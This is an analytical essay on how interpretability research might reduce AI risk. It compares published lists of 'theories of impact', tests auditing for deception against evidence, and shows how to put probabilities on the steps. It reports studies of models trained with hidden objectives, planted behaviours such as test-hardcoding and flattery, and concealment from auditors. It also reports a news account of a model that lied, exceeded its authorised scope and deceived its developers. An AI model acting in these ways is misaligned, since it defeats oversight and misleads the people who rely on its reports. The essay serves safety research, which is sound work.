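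Others in the group thought a model might avoid detection anyway. If it expected somebody to scan its mind, it could develop habits that led to harmful actions without any deceptive thought at the time. They preferred to use the tools during training, to stop deceptive models from developing. They argued that a sophisticated deceiver could fool the tools, but that training would have to produce an unsophisticated one first, which the tools would catch.

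The disagreement is about whether training breaks the tool before the tool removes the deception. Researchers can at least begin to test this on current models by training against a detector and checking whether the bad behaviour has gone or has only become harder to see. They could not have designed this experiment from the scores.

### Other lists from 2022 and 2023

At least three more lists followed by July 2022. Evan Murphy's, from May, covered fewer routes in much more depth. Murphy described seven best-case scenarios:

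1. full understanding of any neural network;
2. reading off a model's goals;
3. reliable lie detection;
4. verifying that a model cares only about the near term;
5. locating its beliefs about what it has observed;
6. detecting whether it models humans;
7. finding its beliefs about how training differs from deployment.

For each one, Murphy asked whether it would help people choose the right training objective, whether it would help ensure that the model adopts that objective, and whether the result could compete on cost and usefulness.

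This depth exposes problems that a one-line entry hides. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that is present whenever a model lies. Developers could then train a model that always passes the lie detector and ask what its goals are. The model might decline to answer, and a perfect lie detector wouldn't help with that. Murphy also noticed that some scenarios include others. A full ability to read a model's goals would include the ability to detect its lies, so the seven scenarios aren't seven separate chances of success.

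Murphy concluded that the most promising scenarios tend to need nearly perfect tools. Even a lie detector that is right 99% of the time might be too risky to rely on. Murphy left the intermediate steps and their probabilities for later work.

*How Interpretability Can Be Impactful*, posted that July, includes a question about how a route could increase existential risk as a side effect. It also describes what each route requires of the tools, such as how much of the model they must cover, how reliable they must be and how much they can cost. Dorner and Gavenčiak (2020) had addressed part of this before Nanda's list existed, by comparing the kinds of interpretability that would benefit different alignment agendas.

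*Impact stories for model internals*, the 2023 workshop exercise, reduced the list to eleven. Its author had found that single items on earlier lists sometimes mixed several ideas or described something that didn't require interpretability. The title refers to "model internals" because some of the uses don't require anyone to understand how the model works inside. For example, a model that usually tries to answer honestly might once give the answer it predicts people will like. A detector could flag unusual activity inside the model without explaining it, and someone could investigate before acting on the answer.

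The workshop is also a useful check on Nanda's ratings. Three safety researchers who commented beforehand each had a different favourite. Participants at the session were most excited about auditing, making models unlearn things, detecting unusual processing, eliciting latent knowledge and general scientific understanding. Auditing did well with both groups, but the participants had chosen to attend a session on model internals, so this isn't strong evidence of what the wider field thought.

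Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) starts from an activity, auditing, instead of a set of tools. Apollo, which audits advanced AI systems, describes five kinds of audit, which cover AI systems, training plans, deployment plans, security, and the institutions involved. Its main argument for testing systems expands on Nanda's mulligan. Good tests let developers try an alignment method, see that it failed, and try again before anyone gets hurt, when they might otherwise discover that a model is misaligned only after releasing it.

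Apollo then lists eight assumptions that its routes depend on. Regulators have to require independent audits, and require action when an audit finds something worrying. Otherwise, Apollo writes, "there is not much point in doing audits". (Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, doubts that stopping one dangerous model helps much if somebody else releases another.) Audits also have to be affordable, models must not escape before anyone has audited them, and developers must not train models to pass the audits. Interpretability has to progress too, because audits in 2023 relied mainly on watching behaviour and so could not rule out a dangerous capability.

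Of the lists from these two years, Apollo's is the most useful for judging a project because it gives readers things to check, such as whether a law requires audits or what an audit costs. If the answer is bad, they can lower their estimate of the route's chance of success. Nanda's entry on auditing gives them nothing similar to check.

### The routes named in 2025

In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a list, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, alongside its essay on pragmatic interpretability. The list includes more modest versions of several of the 2022 routes.

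The biggest change is to auditing. In 2022 the goal was enough confidence to deploy a model, which the team now calls "universal exoneration". In 2025 the team wants to investigate particular incidents, which it calls "narrow incrimination". For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into the code that monitors it, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or just confused, because only scheming would justify raising the alarm. The team thinks interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights, including unexpected ones, but weak at giving complete or precise explanations, so it chose routes that don't need them.

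This makes the route much more achievable, but it leaves out the case that worried people most in 2022. The team admits that it is solving an easier problem, and that its approach doesn't help anyone decide what to do about a model that seems aligned but might be deceiving them.

The force-multiplier route, rated highest in 2022, is now several specific jobs that support other areas of safety. One is suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Another is comparing a model before and after a safety technique is applied, to see what the technique changed. A third is keeping a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, readable enough for monitors to use. These jobs are easier to judge than "alignment research will go faster" because each has an obvious user.

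Monitoring models in use was not on Nanda's list, but it is one of the main routes to impact in 2025. The team wants to get useful work out of models that may be misaligned, while catching any attempt to do something terrible. Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, suit this because they reuse computation the model has already done. They need so little extra compute that they can run constantly, and slower methods can examine whatever they flag.

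The argument about using interpretability in training has moved towards the modest version of Nanda's entry. The team expects that any such method would break under enough pressure from training, as Nanda feared, but it is optimistic about gently pushing a model from one solution to another. In one method, researchers remove the directions in a model's activity that represent an unwanted concept while they train it further. The team also names two drawbacks. Companies would have to change their training systems considerably, so the benefit would need to be large, and simply improving the training data is an extremely strong alternative.

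Models had also changed by 2025, when much of the interesting behaviour in leading models involved long chains of thought. The team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can take roughly 100 sequential steps of computation to produce a single token (a word or part of a word), and about 100,000 over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens. Most existing tools study one token at a time, so a full explanation of such a model's behaviour is further away than it could have seemed when the 2022 lists were written.

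Microscope AI, trust between developers, and the entries on norms, regulation and culture are no longer among the main routes to impact. Persuasion now appears mostly as the need for rigorous evidence about an incident. The team thinks this evidence would also be valuable to people who want AI progress to slow down or pause.

A missing entry doesn't necessarily mean that a route has failed, because Nanda collected arguments from anyone who had one, while the DeepMind team was choosing work that suited its own skills. Interpretability could still help regulators even if other work suits this team better. But the move towards practical uses extends beyond DeepMind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the wider field, also gives prominence to monitoring, auditing and controlling behaviour as applications. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes judging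 interpretability research partly by what its explanations enable people to do, so the standard would include who uses an explanation and what they do with it.

### What a list can and cannot do

A long list makes it harder to dismiss a field with one argument. A proof that training always breaks interpretability tools would refute one or two of Nanda's entries, but auditing a finished model might still work. Researchers can also use a list to find out quickly that they are doing similar work for different reasons.

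The list is much less useful for deciding whether to fund a project, because its entries leave out most of the steps. The entry on regulation goes directly from better auditing tools to more effective rules, without mentioning what a rule would require or what a regulator would do about a company that broke it.

Short entries are also easy to misread. One reader of Nanda's list was surprised that it didn't mention using interpretability to extract scientific knowledge from AI models. Nanda replied that he would put this under microscope AI, but the reader hadn't recognised it there. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats scientific insight as a benefit in its own right, since models can predict patterns in DNA and proteins without giving biologists any understanding of them. The method may be the same whether the aim is scientific insight or avoiding the deployment of a dangerous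 agent, but only the second aim is clearly a route to lower catastrophic risk.

Nanda's list of twenty entries has no probabilities, and its length can make the overall case look stronger than it is. Many of the entries depend on the same tools working on much more capable models, so they could fail together.

It also leaves out harms, although Segerie argues that any such list should explain why the benefits outweigh them. For example, a better understanding of models could help developers make them more powerful. Some of the other lists do mention harms. *Impact stories for model internals* warns that progress in interpretability could give people a false sense of security, and Apollo gives a similar warning about audits, which a developer could also use for safetywashing.

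Comparison with other methods is rarer, although *Impact stories for model internals* calls for it and DeepMind's team names the alternative that interpretability would have to beat in training. The fullest comparison is in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues. It compares mechanistic methods with behavioural ones and discusses when mechanistic understanding becomes necessary. It also lists opportunity cost among the field's risks, since money and people that go into interpretability can't go into other work.

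Some time after Segerie's critique, Nanda revisited his list and still agreed with its main point, that interpretability could help in many ways. He wavered on whether researchers should think about theories of impact day to day or just do good science and take easy opportunities to be useful. Either way, he thought having several routes to impact in mind was better than reasoning backwards from one "specific and fragile theory of change".

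This is sensible advice for a researcher, especially if the method is general. Somebody who builds better probes may not know whether developers will use them to catch criminals misusing a model or to catch a scheming model, and doesn't need to decide yet. The advice is less useful to a funder, who can learn more from one route to impact explained step by step than from eight summarized in a line each.

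DeepMind's list includes some research areas chosen by working backwards from a theory of change and others that the team calls "robustly useful settings", which resemble some aspect of future models and could be useful in several ways. Understanding long chains of thought is one such setting, because it could help researchers investigate incidents, check behaviour that a monitor has flagged, and answer basic questions about how models think. A project in one of these settings doesn't need a single confident theory of change, but the researchers should have at least one somewhat plausible story about how it helps, and keep it in mind as they work.

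## How to test whether each step is plausible

Setting out a route step by step shows what has to go right, but not how likely that is. Six tests, taken in order, will find most of the weak steps:

1. If the research fully succeeded, would risk fall?
2. Is there evidence that researchers can do the technical part?
3. Would anyone with power act on the result?
4. Does a simpler method do the same job?
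5. Would it have happened anyway?
6. Could the work also raise risk?

Testing in this order saves effort. The first test assumes the experiments will succeed, so it can be done without running them, and a route that fails it isn't worth checking further. Harm comes last because it is easier to weigh once you know how much good the work might do.

Auditing a model's internals for deception is a good route to practise on, since people have argued about it for years and some have now run experiments. Researchers build tools that can tell from a model's internal activity whether it is deceiving people. Developers use the tools before a release and withhold or retrain any model that fails. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie called this the main motivation for interpretability research in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), and argued that it was out of reach.

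### If it succeeded, would risk fall?

Segerie thinks plenty of danger would remain even if the tools worked perfectly, because many paths to catastrophe involve no deceptive AI. He estimates that at least half of the risks on a list from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, don't directly involve deception. He also points out that atomic bombs are still dangerous even though people fully understand how they work.

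This objection limits how much risk the route can reduce, but doesn't refute it. A researcher can account for the limit by claiming to reduce the risk from deceptive models, rather than the risk from AI as a whole. The limit depends on how much of the danger comes from deception, which people disagree about. Segerie would rather see more work on coordination between companies and governments. He thinks enough coordination would prevent a catastrophe, and that no amount of interpretability would.

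Even a tool that read a model's thoughts perfectly could miss that the model is deceptive. Segerie quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when somebody examines it. A robot that cleans factories has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but might still take the chance if it came.

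Knowing how a model will behave when it first gets a real opportunity would remove much more of the risk than catching it in the middle of a lie, but reading the model's current thoughts may not be enough to know this. Researchers should specify which of the two their tools are for.

### Is there evidence that the tools can work?

By 2023, interpretability had made very little progress toward dealing with deception. Segerie used Hubinger's scale of eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offered any means of dealing with deception. Segerie estimated that the field had reached level 2 and had already met negative results at level 4. One of the best worked-out explanations of a language model's behaviour covered how GPT-2 small, tiny by later standards, prefers "Mary" to "John" as the next word of a sentence. Segerie estimated that fully understanding this explanation would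 take a three-hour video, and the explanation didn't cover why the model was considering those two names.

He also criticised the idea of listing every feature in a model and checking each one for danger. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system, or to one that is simply good at recognising guns. The danger depends on how the features work together and what the model does in the world, so a list of features may not reveal it.

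One commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* tried to work out how long a complete explanation would be. For a model with a trillion parameters, the answer was at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages. The commenter thought mechanistic interpretability would have to succeed on roughly this scale to be useful, and that it was very far from doing so. (Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, objected to judging new science this way at all.)

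But an auditor may not need 200,000 pages. Most of the evidence since 2023 comes from less demanding experiments, in which researchers plant something in a model and test whether anyone can find it.

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, getting high rewards by exploiting flaws in how its trainers scored it, and then trained the model to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated without knowing the objective, and three found it. This was an advance on explaining "Mary" and "John". But the investigators could also search the training data, which Google DeepMind's team considers a serious weakness. The exercise is good evidence that people with generous access can find a planted goal. It is weaker evidence that they succeeded because they looked inside the model,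 and it covers only one model.

OpenAI's work from the same year is more clearly about internals. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, wanted to know what causes emergent misalignment, in which one narrow bad habit spreads. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of them active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They proceeded in four steps:

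1. They trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, and measured how active each feature was before and after, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misbehaviour.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen the most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these, to see which ones caused misbehaviour, and ended up with ten.
4. They looked up what kind of text normally activates those ten.

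The most powerful feature, called the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o made the model misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies made them behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the main set from every aligned one.

The most important result for auditing came from mixing good and bad training data. When only 5% of the data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, but the behavioural test still gave a misalignment score of 0%. The test didn't detect misbehaviour until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code, so monitoring the feature would have warned an auditor earlier.

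In another case, the feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although the model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Other behavioural tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, so behavioural testing also detected the problem that the feature revealed. A reader of Segerie's post therefore goes too far in citing this case as proof that his pessimism about deception is out of date.

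Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their audit was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grading program could recognise it, and they were comparing a model with itself just before and after a short period of training. Somebody auditing a new model has none of these advantages. When Wang and colleagues ranked the features without using the prompts that bring out misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature still came in the top 100. An auditor reading through those 100 might have noticed it, but would then have needed another way to show that it mattered.

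The 2026 evidence is less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark for finding planted behaviours. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

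With nothing but ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Whether internals tools improved on this depended on how the models had learned their behaviour and how hard the researchers had trained them not to confess:

| Group of models | Effect of adding an internals tool (average of five) |
|---|---|
| Learned from written descriptions, milder training against confessing | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
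| Learned from example conversations, milder training | Almost none |
| Learned from written descriptions, stronger training | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| Learned from example conversations, stronger training | Success fell by 3.8 percentage points |

Sometimes a tool produced a good clue and the agent failed to use it. One model cheated at programming by writing the tests' expected answers into its code. The SAE showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better with the same clue, so the failure was partly due to the agent.

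In other ways a real audit would be harder. An auditor with ten suspicions, one of them correct, still has to find out which one. Narrow training of this kind may also leave clearer traces inside a model than misalignment that develops on its own. And because all 56 models had a hidden behavior, the benchmark doesn't measure the rate of false alarms, which a developer would want to know before holding back a product.

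Nobody can score an audit of a released model this way, because nobody knows what the audit should find. Models with planted flaws are valuable for that reason, but it also means that audit success rates on them don't transfer to a model such as Sonnet 4.5.

Segerie had revised his own view before most of these results. More than a year after the critique, he went through it claim by claim and marked how likely each was to have been right. He had been surprised by how well SAEs worked, and by how well probes caught models with planted triggers for bad behaviour. He now thought "out of reach" was a little too strong for auditing deception with interpretability, and said instead that auditing for deception without it is currently much simpler.

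### Would anyone act on the result?

In a 2022 comment on Nanda's longlist, Rohin Shah made what is still the sharpest objection to auditing. He argued that if an audit finds that a model is fine, the model would have been fine without the audit. If the audit finds that the model would kill everyone, its developer doesn't deploy it, but another developer tries the same approach without the auditing tools, or without the care to use them, and unintentionally destroys the world.

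He saw one solution, which was to gain time by showing the finding to everyone else. This matters only if people are uncertain about the danger beforehand, the evidence from the tools convinces most of them, and the extra time changes the outcome. Shah preferred using interpretability during training, where fewer conditions have to hold. He added that counting conditions isn't enough, because each has its own probability.

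Another commenter proposed some more optimistic versions. Every major developer might have the tools. A developer with a long lead might have time to try again after a bad audit. Or one developer might warn the rest that a certain way of training keeps producing unsafe models, and the rest might take the warning seriously. Shah agreed that these were plausible.

In March 2023 he returned to the comment and wrote that it understated the value of audits. He argued that if rivals know a developer audits its models deeply, they will worry less that it is about to release something risky, and may be less inclined to race to beat it. He had no strong opinion on how this would play out.

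In the original argument, an audit is useful only when it finds something bad. With the addition, it could also help when it finds nothing, but only if rivals know about it and can tell a deep audit from a superficial one. The audit would have the same effect if the tools were poor but everybody wrongly trusted them, which would be dangerous. A researcher relying on this effect should therefore plan for outsiders to check the tools.

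Charlie Steiner, replying to Shah, argued that if a model fails an audit and developers retrain it without understanding what went wrong, they will probably get the same result. Wang and colleagues, however, found that training a misaligned model on 120 examples of correct code almost eliminated its misbehaviour, and that correct health advice worked nearly as well. They warn that this applies only to the specific type of misalignment they studied.

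Until recently, we could only guess whether a developer would hold back a valuable model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. The same article reported that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement at working without human help, so cancelling the release was a real sacrifice.

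This is much better evidence than anything available in 2023, but it supports a slightly different route, because both evaluations Jain named concern what the model did and neither requires looking inside it. A worrying pattern of internal activity would be harder to explain to a chief executive than a model that lied about its work. OpenAI also had another model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier the same month, and a company without one might decide differently.

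Shah's main worry also remains. OpenAI's decision kept one model off the market, and it doesn't stop another developer from releasing something similar.

### Would a simpler method do the same job?

Segerie's most general claim was that other methods will probably work better than interpretability for almost any practical goal. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would most likely have done so by ordinary prompting. He listed substitutes for looking inside a model, including using adversarial inputs, checking its answers for consistency, studying small models built to deceive, and reading the chain of thought.

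Hubinger replied in the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that he thought detecting and discouraging deception would be even harder without interpretability. A model doesn't have to write out its deception in readable form. Even if it did, developers would still have to discourage the deception, and training the model not to write such things might just make it better at hiding it. Interpretability might let developers select directly for the kinds of thinking they want.

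Segerie and Hubinger are partly discussing different tasks, since most of Segerie's substitutes are ways of finding or studying deception, while much of Hubinger's reply is about removing it. Hubinger's worry about training against the chain of thought also applies to training against an interpretability tool, as Nanda had already argued. His more relevant point for an audit is that good behavioural tests will probably need interpretability. The Sonnet 4.5 audit supports this, because its behavioural tests showed no apparent problems until Lindsey's team steered the model.

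However, the direct comparison supports Segerie's view on finding hidden behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave their agent tools that don't use the target's internals. With the best of these tools, a second AI model writes varied prompts and the agent reads the target's responses.

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
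| Many attempts at getting the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many answers with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the group of models that was easiest to audit, some were sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with an SAE, and in 14 with a tool that describes internal activity in plain words. Two of the prompting tools reached 15. Without them in the comparison, this would have looked like a striking result for interpretability. On another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, none of the internals tools helped, while one of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 on another.

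Some of this gap comes from how the tools are set up. The three prompting techniques did no better than ordinary conversation when the second model wasn't writing the prompts. Internals tools might improve as much if someone found the right way to present their output, although Sheshadri's team had already put several rounds of filtering into theirs.

Prompting has also failed at some tasks. In another 2025 exercise, investigators tried to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests, and talking to the models wasn't enough. Examining the models' internals might not have worked either, but this is a place for researchers to look for a problem that prompting leaves unsolved.

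Nanda had also changed his mind by 2025. He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards against deception, and he came to think that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing would provide them for an AI far beyond human ability. Interpretability tools miss things, nobody has a ground truth to check them against, and failing to find deception is very different from showing that there is none. He thought people had been holding behavioural methods to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. (He made an exception for breakthroughs, especially ones that come from AI systems doing the research.)

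He still wanted both, as layers of defence. A weak method adds something if it makes different mistakes from the others, and probes take little enough computation to run all the time. An internals tool meant to replace prompting must do better overall, but one used as an extra layer only has to catch cases that the other layers miss. A researcher can measure this directly by running the tool and the other layers on the same models and counting those cases. *AuditBench* provides some of this evidence. The two best internals tools each beat ordinary conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours, but an auditor would also want to know what they add to the best prompting tools.

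In his later review, Segerie stood by his general claim but doubted it would hold in future. He couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical job on a realistic task.

### Would it have happened anyway?

By 2023, interpretability was crowded, at least among newcomers. Segerie found that 14 of the 16 projects at the end of that year's ARENA, a training course for AI safety engineers, were on interpretability. Hackathons on interpretability drew about three times as many participants as those on other technical topics. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research all had interpretability teams. One more project would probably have brought results only slightly sooner.

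That is the counterfactual for the work, and the one for the person can be quite different, as an organiser of the ARENA course pointed out in reply. The organiser said that the projects were there to teach engineering, and that they had chosen interpretability over a career in finance rather than over another kind of safety research. Another commenter argued that research effort isn't interchangeable, because people do poor work on problems that don't excite them, and interpretability gives quick feedback and suits people who already know machine learning. A funder deciding whether to pay for a project should mostly consider the counterfactual for the work, while a training programme deciding what to teach has reason to consider the one for the person as well.

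Segerie later reported, with approval, that ARENA, MATS and another course had broadened what they teach. But the companies have continued this work. Everyone on the persona study worked at OpenAI, and the hidden-objective exercise was Anthropic's own. *AuditBench* came from researchers from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, MATS and the University of Freiburg. Anyone proposing another general auditing tool has to explain why these groups wouldn't have built it a few months later.

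Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, agent and training data, so an outsider can now test a new tool without access to any company's systems, and can publish an unflattering result about a tool that a company relies on. Companies have less reason to do this themselves, so this work is probably a better choice for someone who wants to make a difference. None of this shows how much sooner any project got its result than someone else would have. Estimating that requires guessing who else was close, and the people best placed to guess are usually working on the same problem.

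### Could the work raise risk?

Segerie thought interpretability might be harmful overall, and gave three main reasons. It can create a false sense of control, because it is easy to feel that you understand a model after a few hours with an elegant explanation. Companies can use it for safetywashing, to make the rest of their work look respectable. A better understanding of models can also make them more powerful. He cited new designs that drew on interpretability findings, and a method for running models faster that closely resembled an interpretability technique. He argued that such insights would probably be easier to use for improving capability than for oversight, because capability is much easier to measure.

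Shah replied that these objections apply to far more than interpretability. Almost any technique for building aligned models could also help build more powerful ones, and training against almost any detector risks teaching the model to fool it. The objections are therefore not a reason to choose another technique over interpretability. Segerie largely accepted this. He actually preferred governance to most technical alignment work, and had chosen to criticize interpretability partly because it was a narrow target.

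He later withdrew much of the argument about capability. In his review he gave himself a 10% to 30% chance of having been right about harm. He had also claimed that the world was too poorly coordinated for anyone to publish interpretability research safely, and he now gave that claim less than a 10% chance of being right. Interpretability hadn't significantly boosted capability by then, and it seemed better at removing abilities than at adding them. He still wouldn't have been very surprised if it led to a new and much more efficient way of training.

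The worry about false confidence has held up better, and measurements now support it. The honesty steering in *AuditBench* was meant to make models more truthful, but it often made them claim misalignment they didn't have. The agent then followed false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, so an auditor would have done better without the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a benchmark built around one way of training models could produce confidence in tools that fail on harder models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on their easiest group of models and 22.2% on their hardest.

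A bad tool makes things worse if a developer releases a model because the tool found no problems. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the tool only wastes some time.

### What moved between 2023 and 2026

| Test | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would risk fall? | Yes, but only the part that comes from deception | The same | None |
| Can researchers do it? | No sign of it on deception | Sometimes, on planted behaviours; unreliable on harder models | Much better |
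| Would anyone act? | Unknown, with a strong argument against | One developer cancelled a release over behavioural tests | Better |
| Is there a simpler method? | Probably | Yes for most planted behaviours; internals may still help as an extra layer | Firmer evidence, similar answer |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Quite likely, in a crowded field | Likely for general tools, less so for independent tests of them | Slightly worse |
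| Could it raise risk? | Yes, through capability and false confidence | Less worry about capability, more evidence of misleading tools | Mixed |

The biggest improvements are in feasibility and action, but they come from different kinds of audit. The studies of internals used models that had planted behaviours and were not going to be released. OpenAI's decision was about a real product, but OpenAI cited tests of behaviour. The route needs a developer to hold back a model because of what a tool found inside it, and neither the studies nor the decision is an example of this.

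Researchers proposing work on this route now could contribute more by choosing harder models than by building another tool for the easy ones. On the hardest group of models in *AuditBench*, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary conversation, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A method that worked on those models would do something that prompting currently can't.

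## How to put probabilities on a theory of impact

Testing a route step by step leaves a reviewer with verdicts such as "probably", "only on easy models" and "one developer did it once". Two reviewers can agree on all of these and still disagree about whether to fund the project, because one takes "probably" to mean 60% and the other 90%. Putting a probability on each step exposes this difference and lets them estimate how much one project could add.

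### Multiplying the steps

A route works only if every step does. Its probability is therefore the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(route) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

Here is the auditing route with invented figures:

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Gain in the total from one more percentage point |
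|---|---|---|
| An advanced model has hidden misalignment | 0.10 | Not a step to raise |
| A detector exists that works on it | 0.20 | 0.00009 |
| The developer uses the detector | 0.6 | 0.00003 |
| The finding changes the developer's decision | 0.5 | 0.000036 |
| The changed decision averts the harm | 0.3 | 0.00006 |

The product is 0.0018, or about 1 in 560. A single project contributes only the change it makes to one of the steps. If a new method raises the second step from 0.20 to 0.21, the total rises to 0.00189, so the project has added 0.00009. The starting figure of 0.20 has to be the chance of a working detector without this project.

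An extra percentage point helps most at the least likely step, but that step may also be the hardest to improve. A project that raised the third step from 0.60 to 0.65 by persuading more developers to use detectors would add 0.00015, more than the new method adds.

The first row works differently because research that made hidden misalignment rarer would reduce risk directly but also lower the product, since detectors would have less to catch. The product measures the value of auditing, so a reviewer can't use it to compare auditing with prevention. That comparison requires the chance of catastrophe with and without each project.

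The table also leaves out harm. Suppose the new method raises the chance that developers trust a detector that misses the misalignment by one percentage point. Suppose also that there is a 0.6 probability that they use it, a 0.1 probability that a clean result leads them to release a model they would otherwise have held back, and a 0.3 probability that harm follows. Multiplying these four numbers by the original 0.10 gives 0.000018, which cancels a fifth of the benefit.

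### What happens when you split a step

The overall probability depends on how finely the route is divided. A reviewer might split the third step, rated 0.6, into three parts: the developer hears about the detector, can afford to run it, and runs it early enough to matter. A rating of 0.8 seems fair for each. But 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.512, so the estimate for the whole route falls by about 15%, although nobody has learned anything new about developers. To keep the step at 0.6, the reviewer would have to rate each part at about 0.84. With six parts, each would need about 0.92, and six ratings of 0.8 would give only 0.26.

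In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 Facebook post, the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against this kind of reasoning. His main example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and given him a 50% chance at each. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had survived four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%.

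Yudkowsky identified three errors:

1. People multiply probabilities that don't take the earlier steps into account. Even those who try to do so rarely change their minds as much as they would if they had watched the earlier steps happen.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome.
3. They prefer middling numbers, so enough stages will make almost anything look unlikely. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

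To match the markets, the probabilities for Trump's last two stages had to be about 90% and 80%. Yudkowsky pointed out that those numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them, and he advised against using the method at all.

His other target was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's calculation of the odds that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones. For example, he had given a low probability to revival being too expensive, because a world that had passed the earlier stages would have very cheap computers. He conceded that such a world is hard to imagine properly, and that this is a reason to take the results less seriously, but he still thought the method was good. Businesses routinely use it to predict how many visitors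 to a website will buy something, and he said it works much better for them than guessing the final figure directly. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post added that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, had used it all the time.

A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to settle whether somebody has made the error. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%, by multiplying together the chances that each of five safeguards would fail. He knew about the fallacy and said he had conditioned each stage on the ones before it. He also pointed out that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply at all. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that saying the estimates are conditional doesn't make them so. He objected especially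 to applying a general view of how uncertain things are to each stage. As an example, he imagined somebody giving humanity a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, which implies a 63% chance of extinction over the century.

The error in Harms's example makes doom look likely, while Bentham's Bulldog's stages make it look unlikely, because splitting a step lowers the probability of whichever outcome needs all the parts to go one way. The mistakes are in the ratings, not the multiplication, and reviewers can catch some of them by rating the whole step before its parts. If they rate the whole step at 0.6 but the ratings of its parts multiply to 0.512, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and they should work out which before going on.

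Describing the world in which the earlier steps have come true also helps. If a detector works on a highly capable model that is hiding something, interpretability has gone surprisingly well. Developers in that world have probably built teams around it, so 0.6 for using the detector may be too low. Conditioning can also lower an estimate. A model with hidden misalignment may be good at concealing it, so the 0.20 should be lower than the chance of a detector that works on models with planted flaws.

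### Routes that share a step

Listing alternative routes corrects the second error Yudkowsky describes, but it is easy to overdo. For example, many of the entries on Neel Nanda's longlist of theories of impact for interpretability depend on the same tools working, so their chances of success are not independent.

Suppose that five routes all need a detector, which has a 0.2 chance of existing, and that each then succeeds with probability 0.5. Each route alone has a 10% chance. If the five were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be:

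1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

But they all fail together if there is no detector. The correct calculation deals with the shared step first and then asks whether at least one of the five succeeds:

0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 19%

Adding more routes can't raise this probability above 20%. A sixth route would add about 0.3 percentage points, though someone who assumed the routes were independent would estimate almost six. Raising the chance of a detector from 20% to 21% would add nearly one point.

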